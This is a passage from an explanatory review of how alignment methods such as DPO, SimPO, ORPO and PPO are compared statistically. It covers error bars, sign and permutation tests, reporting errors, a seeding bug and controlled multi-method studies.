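Readers can also mistake a tie for a win when the error estimates appear only in an appendix. In their main results, Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates with Llama-3-Instruct of 33.8% for SimPO and 33.1% for R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length, without intervals. The intervals in the appendix overlap, running from 32.0% to 35.9% for SimPO and from 30.9% to 35.3% for R-DPO.

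The appendix also labels the standard errors of the AlpacaEval 2 win rates as standard deviations. A reader who took the label literally might divide the reported 1.4 by the square root of 805 and get a standard error of 0.05 points. SimPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO in raw win rate would then look like about 37 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.3. Another reader might take the figure for variation between training runs, which nobody measured.

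Ranks don't show how large the gaps between methods are. Sun and colleagues average each method's MT-Bench scores over four models and rank the results. DPO ties for third at 9.05 and SimPO is sixth at 8.98, a difference of 0.07 points. KTO, in tenth place, scores 0.65 points more than the untrained starting models in eleventh. Averaging ranks over several benchmarks has the same problem, since a method that wins two benchmarks by 0.01 and loses a third by ten points would have the better average rank.

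Average scores can also depend on arbitrary choices about how benchmarks are weighted. In a test with 20% of the training labels deliberately reversed, γ-SimPO comes first with an average of 24.7, ahead of another SimPO variant, β-SimPO, at 24.4. The average includes one win rate from Arena-Hard but two from AlpacaEval 2, both based on the same responses and judgments. β-SimPO leads on the two AlpacaEval 2 measures by 0.4 and 1.6 points and trails on Arena-Hard by 3.0. If each benchmark counted once, γ-SimPO's lead would be 1.0 points instead of 0.3.

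### Two versions of the SimPO results

Clerical errors can be larger than the gains that papers claim. Meng and colleagues report win rates for ten checkpoints for each of four starting models twice, once in the main results and again in the appendix with the error estimates. Of the 120 win rates, 13 differ between the two, ten of them by more than one point.

| Starting model | Method | Measure | Main results (%) | Appendix (%) | Difference |
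|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | CPO | Arena-Hard | 5.8 | 11.6 | 5.8 points |
| Llama-3-Base | CPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 8.1 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | SLiC-HF | Arena-Hard | 6.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | SLiC-HF | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 13.7 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | RRHF | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 10.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Base | R-DPO | Arena-Hard | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.9 |

The appendix is more likely to be right about the AlpacaEval 2 win rates that switched rows on Llama-3-Base. It lists CPO's responses as the longest, and CPO also produced the longest Arena-Hard responses on the other three starting models. Switched rows can't explain the Arena-Hard discrepancies for these methods, because the numbers themselves differ, not just their order.

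The errors affect comparisons among the weaker methods. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base, CPO is last of the nine preference-trained checkpoints in the main results but sixth in the appendix. The main conclusion is unaffected, because SimPO's and DPO's scores each differ by at most 0.1 points between the two, and SimPO is far ahead of all the affected methods. The errors also carry over to any comparison that reuses these scores as baselines.

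### Whether small gains in the same direction add up

A reasonable defence of small gains is that they usually appear on several models or benchmarks at once. If a new method leads on every model and every benchmark, each lead may be within the noise, but together they seem unlikely to be chance. The sign test makes this argument precise by counting wins and losses, dropping ties, and calculating how often a fair coin would give a result at least as one-sided.

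Meng and colleagues compare SimPO with DPO on four starting models and five measures, counting the two MT-Bench judges separately. SimPO wins 15 of the 20 comparisons and ties the other five. The probability that a fair coin lands the same way 15 times in a row is $2 \times 0.5^{15}$, or about 0.00006.

But the 15 wins come from only four pairs of training runs, and a lucky SimPO run would probably do well on several benchmarks at once, so the wins aren't independent trials. If each starting model counts as one trial, SimPO wins four out of four, and the p-value is $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$. Four models are too few for a sign test to reach the 5% level, which would take six wins out of six.

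The sign test also ignores the size of the leads. The t-test, which accounts for size, gave a p-value of about 0.04 for SimPO's four Arena-Hard leads. In the results of Sun and colleagues, γ-SimPO leads SimPO by 5.8, 2.2, 6.7 and 5.8 points, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.014. If the first lead were 0.8 points, as the higher published score for SimPO suggests, the p-value would rise to about 0.07, so one weak baseline checkpoint can affect the result as much as a statistical correction.

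Averaging works less well when the comparisons share prompts. Suppose a method leads by one point on each of four models, and each lead has a standard error of 1.5. If the errors were independent, the average lead would have a standard error of 0.75. If they have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of an average over $k$ models is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of a single lead. With $\rho = 0.5$, this gives 1.19 for four models, and adding more models could never bring it below 1.06. Only new prompts would.

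If the models share training data and a judge that favors the style a method produces, the method will lead on every model for that reason. A sign test can show that the lead is consistent, but not that the responses are better. Small gains add up to stronger evidence when they come from different prompts, preference data and judges, but papers that follow the SimPO setup share most of these.

### What an adequate report contains

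NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors must say whether they report error bars or other information about the statistical significance of their experiments. They should state which sources of variation the error bars include, such as initialisation or the choice of test data, how they calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. The checklist also covers training details, including how authors chose their settings. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as needing too much compute.

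These requirements would prevent some of the problems described above, but not all of them. An interval for each checkpoint in an appendix can satisfy the question about error bars without telling readers whether any two checkpoints differ. The checklist also doesn't explicitly ask how many settings the authors tried for each method. A reader who wants to judge a claim about two alignment methods needs the following:

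- the number of settings tried for each method, and the prompts used to choose among them
- the number of training runs per method, with the score of each run
- the gap in percentage points or grade points, with a paired confidence interval and a statement of which noise it includes
- the main comparison, named in advance, and a correction for any others presented as findings
- the versions of the benchmark, judge and baseline model, and the source of every score or checkpoint from earlier work
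- the responses and the judgments on each prompt

Only repeated training takes much computing time. The rest is mostly information that the researchers already have.

The claim by Sun and colleagues about Mistral-7B-Instruct shows how much a sentence can change. They write that γ-SimPO "outperforms the baseline SimPO by 6.5% (LC) and 7.1% (WR)" on AlpacaEval 2, where the abbreviations stand for the length-controlled and raw win rates. Their table gives standard errors of 1.39 and 1.38 points for the two raw win rates, and none for the length-controlled ones. With those figures, the sentence could read:

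On AlpacaEval 2, one γ-SimPO checkpoint had a raw win rate of 33.0% and one SimPO checkpoint had 30.8%. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.2-point gap is about −1.6 to 6.0 points, assuming independent errors and leaving out variation between training runs. The length-controlled gap was 1.9 points, and its error is unknown.

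## What controlled comparisons of alignment methods have found

Researchers who introduce an alignment method usually choose the data, starting model and settings themselves, so a gap in their results may come from any of these. In a controlled comparison, researchers train the same starting model on the same data with each method, tune each method's settings, and evaluate all the resulting models in the same way.

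The advantages of newer methods often shrink in controlled comparisons. Meng and colleagues tuned every method they compared with SimPO and noted that many variants of DPO had no advantage over DPO itself. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a small test of IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two Amazon review-writing tasks. None was consistently better than DPO, and in several cases their reviews matched the real ones noticeably less well.

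### Eight methods with a shared search over settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, using about 651 GPU-days. They group the methods by the form of the loss. Every method gives each response a score $r$. In DPO, $r$ is the change in the response's log probability due to training, and in ORPO it is the response's log odds.

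DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's, $r_w - r_l$. APO-Zero, NCA and ASFT have pointwise losses, which use separate terms to push $r_w$ up and $r_l$ down, regardless of the difference between them. Cal-DPO has terms of both kinds, but the researchers count it as pointwise.

Each starting model was given supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and then trained with each method on UltraFeedback. Most methods were tried with four learning rates and at least six values of $\beta$, with one model trained per combination. The number of combinations varied by method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the listed settings come to 7 for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and 36 for NCA. Overall, the pointwise methods had 112 combinations and the pairwise methods had 67, so a smaller search can't explain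 why the pointwise methods did worse.

| Method | Loss | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 8B, average of best three settings (%) | 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
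| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. On the 3B model, all eight rates are within 1.1 points. On the 8B model, the pairwise methods average 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones, and every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on all three benchmarks. The differences within the pairwise group are much smaller. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and if each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, like those reported for IPO and SimPO, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points.

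ORPO's first place also depends on a single good run. Each reported AlpacaEval 2 score is the highest from that method's search, so luck probably inflates it. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's best three settings instead, ORPO fell from first to last among the pairwise methods. All four pairwise methods still scored well above the pointwise methods.

On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Among the pairwise methods, IPO led SimPO by 1.5 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, while SimPO led IPO by 6.4 points on Arena-Hard (22.3% to 15.9%). The published intervals imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for the Arena-Hard gap, so the gap is statistically significant even if the true standard error is twice as large. It may still reflect the choice of settings, which the researchers appear to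 have based on AlpacaEval 2 scores.

The methods performed almost equally well on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained the 3B model with each method and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. Seven methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise method, had the highest win rate.

### How the training pipeline changes the ranking

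ORPO and ASFT were designed to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, whereas DPO follows a separate supervised stage. Comparing the methods this way would make it unclear whether a difference in results came from the loss or the training procedure. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ORPO and ASFT on Llama 3.1 8B both with and without a separate supervised stage, using UltraFeedback for supervised as well as preference training.

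In its original form, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, against 23.4% for DPO. Fine-tuning the model first and then using only ORPO's preference term raised its win rate to 24.1%, which turned an apparent deficit of 8.6 points into a lead of 0.7. The same change helped ASFT less, raising its win rate from 14.5% to 16.4%.

They also added a $\beta$ setting to the ORPO and ASFT losses, which lacked one. Tuning it raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on the 8B model by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On the Reddit summarisation task, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. A researcher who had compared the untuned versions could easily have concluded that ASFT doesn't work for summarisation.

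### The permutation test over 70 groupings

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the pairwise methods were ahead of the pointwise methods by chance. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. For each split, they calculated the difference between the groups' average scores. If performance were unrelated to whether a method was pairwise or pointwise, the real split would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 70. On the 8B model, the real split gave the largest difference on every measure, so the p-value was $1/70 \approx 0.014$.

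This test cannot give a lower p-value, however large the gap. The table shows the difference between the group averages and its p-value for each measure.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 points (p = 0.057) | 5.13 points (p = 0.014) |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 points (p = 0.014) | 7.36 points (p = 0.014) |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 points (p = 0.014) | 4.85 points (p = 0.014) |
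| MT-Bench | 0.01 grade points (p = 0.443) | 0.25 grade points (p = 0.014) |

A raw gap of 1.5 points on the 3B model has the same p-value as one of 7.4 points on the 8B model, because both groupings separate the methods perfectly. The test is also one-sided, so it tests only for a pairwise advantage. The minimum p-value of a two-sided test would be $2/70 \approx 0.029$. A Bonferroni correction for all eight tests would lower the threshold to about 0.006, which no result could reach.

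The test treats each method as one observation, so it can detect a pattern across methods even though each has only one final checkpoint. Luck in training, generation or judging that affected single checkpoints would scatter the scores and make perfect separation less likely. The test can't show that any particular pairwise method is better than another, or even that DPO is better than NCA.

Together, the four p-values of 0.014 on the 8B model are not much stronger evidence than one, because they come from the same eight checkpoints. The Mistral result is more informative because it comes from new training runs, which makes chance in training a less likely explanation. But it compares the same eight methods. If the four leading methods did well because of some other feature they share, they would lead again on a new model, and the labels would again match the ranking perfectly.

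The p-value also depends on how and when the researchers chose the grouping. Cal-DPO could reasonably belong to either group, and counting it as pairwise would make the separation on the 8B model imperfect. The p-value would be meaningless if the researchers chose the grouping feature because the top four methods happened to share it.

### Whether the pairwise form causes the advantage

Experiments that change only the form of the loss give better evidence about the cause. ORPO and ASFT both use the log odds as their score, but ORPO compares the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, while ASFT treats them separately. On the 8B model, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 28.3% and ASFT had 20.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the scores from AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss.

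They tested these losses on Qwen2.5 models, using six mathematics benchmarks that need no AI judge. On the 14-billion-parameter model, AlphaPO averaged 31.6% in its pairwise version and 29.2% in its pointwise version, while f-DPO averaged 28.4% pairwise and 27.5% pointwise. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the pairwise versions led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

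The original eight methods showed a similar pattern in mathematics. On the 14B model, all four pairwise methods again scored higher than the other four, by an average of 1.5 points. On the 7B model, the groups overlapped, with Cal-DPO and ASFT both scoring higher than SimPO. A judge's preference for a certain style can't explain these results, but the smaller differences are uncertain because each setting had only one training run.

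The proposed explanation starts from what happens when both scores for a prompt shift by the same amount. Suppose the winner's score is 3 and the loser's is 1. With a DPO-style loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, the loss is 0.13. If both scores fall by 2, the difference is unchanged and so is the loss. ASFT's loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The same shift lowers the pointwise loss from 1.36 to 0.63, even though the model distinguishes the two responses no better than before. Training with a pointwise loss therefore partly adjusts the general level of the scores for each prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses capacity the model could have used to rank difficult pairs. On very easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it can neither adjust the level nor rank the pairs well, so the gap would appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

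One test of the idea used tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units, each trained 1,000 times on artificial data. When all prompts had the same average score, every loss performed equally well at ranking responses. When average scores differed between prompts, the pairwise losses did better in networks with three units, but the gap disappeared in networks with more than four. This supports the mechanism in a simple setting, but a three-unit network is much simpler than a language model. The argument also covers only training on a fixed set of pairs, not methods in which the model generates new responses during training.

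### Twenty DPO variants with five seeds each

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, addressed the lack of repeated training more directly by training Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants, with five seeds for each method. All 100 runs shared the same code and data. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and Li scored the trained models by their accuracy on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. Because the study measured mathematics accuracy rather than win rate, its results may not carry over to chat benchmarks.

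Li compared 19 variants with DPO. On average, eleven scored higher than DPO and eight scored lower. Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which set the significance threshold at 0.0026. The table shows DPO and eight of the 19 variants.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs | Gap to DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
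| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO after the correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss function make a difference of about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

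The results don't support such a strong conclusion. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has an uncorrected 95% interval from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. It fails the corrected test mainly because five runs is a small sample and DPO's results vary widely. If two methods each had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, five runs of each would have 80% power to detect a true gap of about 4.6 points at the 5% level. At the corrected threshold, the gap would have to be nearly 8 points for the same power. By this calculation, the design has about 10% power to detect a one-point difference even without the correction, whereas Li states that it has 80%.

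The failure to find a better variant therefore rules out only very large improvements. It doesn't show that the variants are equivalent, which would require a test against a margin chosen in advance. ORPO remains a promising candidate for a larger trial on mathematics.

Li also used default settings for the variants instead of tuning each one. Many users do the same, but untuned settings can make a good method look bad. The settings listed for SimPO are $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5.

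Dividing SimPO's margin by $\beta$ gives its target gap between the winner's and loser's average log probability per token. In Li's setup the target is 5, which means the winner's tokens would typically be about 150 times as probable as the loser's. In the four main SimPO setups of Meng and colleagues, it is between 0.12 and 0.8, or at most a factor of about 2.2. SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is far too large to be noise, but it may be due more to the large target gap than to the method.

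### A software fault and the results at other sizes

Li found a bug that had removed almost all variation between seeds in earlier runs. The training software shuffled its data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 by default. Li's code never passed it the training seed, so runs with different seeds used the data in the same order and produced identical models. DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, and the resulting standard deviation of zero could have been mistaken for stability.

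After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the order of the five methods stayed the same. IPO averaged 52.2%, and its lowest score was 2.4 points above DPO's highest. IPO was not significantly better than DPO in the 20-variant comparison, but these reruns suggest its lead may be real.

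Some uncertainty remains about the 100 runs. According to an appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses for all five seeds. Identical models should have identical accuracy, because Li used greedy decoding, but the reported accuracy has a nonzero standard deviation for every variant. The remark may describe runs from before the fix, but Li doesn't explain the discrepancy.

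The ranking changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and supervised fine-tuning (76.4%). At 1.5 billion, supervised fine-tuning was the best of these five and SimPO the worst. Li points out that *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, used only one model size and so could not have detected such a change.

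Each 7B result is effectively from one training run, and some methods have a reported standard deviation of 0.0 because of the seed fault. SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO has a standard error of about 1.4 from the sampling of problems alone, or about 1.0 if Wang's rule of thumb for pairing holds here. It is unknown how much the lead would change with a second training run.

SimPO's first place also depends on how the evaluation software extracts the answers. The scores above come from a method that requires the answer in a specific format. With more lenient extraction, SimPO's accuracy falls to 81.0% and DPO's rises to 85.0%, which puts SimPO fourth of the five.

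Formatting affects the comparison between model sizes too. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% under the strict rule but 62.9% under the lenient one. Li estimates that model size matters about fifty times as much as the loss function, but much of the gain from 3B to 7B comes from answers that the smaller model already had right and only formatted badly.

The methods scored nearly the same on harder mathematics. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five different methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. This range is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.6 points. Li describes the ranking as inverted, with SimPO rising to second place, but the order means very little when the differences are this small.

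### Better preference data and a stronger starting model

Meng and colleagues reported that differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good. They based this on relabelling the Llama-3-Instruct preference data with a better reward model, ArmoRM, and retraining with all nine methods. The table shows the win rates of the four leading methods with the old and new labels.

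| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 | 37.9 → 47.5 | 32.6 → 35.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 → 46.8 | 35.6 → 42.4 | 30.5 → 36.6 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 → 48.0 | 37.8 → 45.8 | 33.1 → 35.1 |
| SimPO | 44.7 → 53.7 | 40.5 → 47.5 | 33.8 → 36.5 |

Better labels made some of the leading methods more alike, but the choice of method still mattered. SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate disappeared, and the range of the four Arena-Hard scores fell from 3.3 points to 1.5. But SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO grew from 4.4 points to 5.5, helped by responses that were 11% shorter on average. Across all nine methods, the range grew on all three measures, for example from 17.8 to 19.8 points in length-controlled win rate.

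Results were also mixed with a stronger starting model. With the original labels, SimPO's Arena-Hard lead over DPO was 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base but only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, while its length-controlled lead grew from 3.8 to 4.4 points. The two setups also used different preference data, so neither change can be attributed to the starting model alone.

The experiment shows how much the data can matter. New labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, almost twice SimPO's original lead over DPO. DPO with the new labels also beat SimPO with the old ones on all three measures.

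### DPO and PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, the older approach that DPO was meant to simplify. PPO uses a different loss from DPO, and it also trains online, which means the language model learns from new responses that it writes during training. A gap between the two methods could therefore come from online training rather than the loss.

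*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, using the same five preference datasets for both. It averaged the results of 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
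| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO was ahead on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. A t-test on the five leads gives a p-value of about 0.04. The leads are small, but each comes from a separate pair of training runs on different data.

The choice of data mattered much more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across these five datasets, and was 51.5 on a newer set of Chatbot Arena votes. Choosing UltraFeedback's winners by the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of by one overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's average lead. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise holds DPO training fixed and varies the dataset, so differences between checkpoints can't come from the loss.

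PPO's advantage also depended on the skill. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.1 across all the instruction-following benchmarks. A paper reporting only AlpacaEval 2 would have given a very different impression of PPO's effect on instruction following. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, written by a member of the project, describes the PPO models as "extremely yappy" and warns against trusting AlpacaEval scores blindly.

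Li found a larger advantage for online training in mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, a reinforcement learning method called SGRPO averaged 58.0% on GSM8K over three seeds, compared with 49.1% for DPO. The gap of 8.9 points is many times the variation between runs. On MATH, the two methods scored almost the same, with 26.6% for SGRPO and 26.5% for DPO. SGRPO needed about eight times as much computing as DPO.

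### Differences between losses that persist

Some differences between losses are large and have a plausible cause. Meng and colleagues tested whether dividing by response length, as SimPO does, would also improve DPO. On Mistral-Base, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the contrast to the preference data. Winning and losing responses differed systematically in length in the Base setup, which length normalisation can correct for, but had similar lengths in the Instruct setup. If they are right, neither version of DPO is better in general, but a developer could predict which one to use by checking response lengths in the preference data.

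Another lasting difference concerns losses with a supervised term, such as ORPO's. This term trains the model to reproduce the winning response. Meng and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy before and after preference training on general chat data.

| Starting model | Before (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
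| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, new labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 66.7 |

ORPO beat DPO by 11 to 20 points in four of the five setups. The standard error of these gaps from sampling problems is at most 2 points. On Llama-3-Instruct with the original labels, all four methods with a supervised term scored at least 64.6%, while none of the five without one scored above 58.2%. If the supervised term made no difference, the chance of all four outscoring the other five would be 1 in 126. ORPO's lead in Li's study fits this pattern, especially since supervised fine-tuning alone beat DPO there by 5.3 points.

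Meng and colleagues also changed only this feature by adding a supervised term to SimPO. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Both changes are several times larger than their sampling error. A developer would probably leave the term out for a chatbot but might well keep it for a mathematics tutor.
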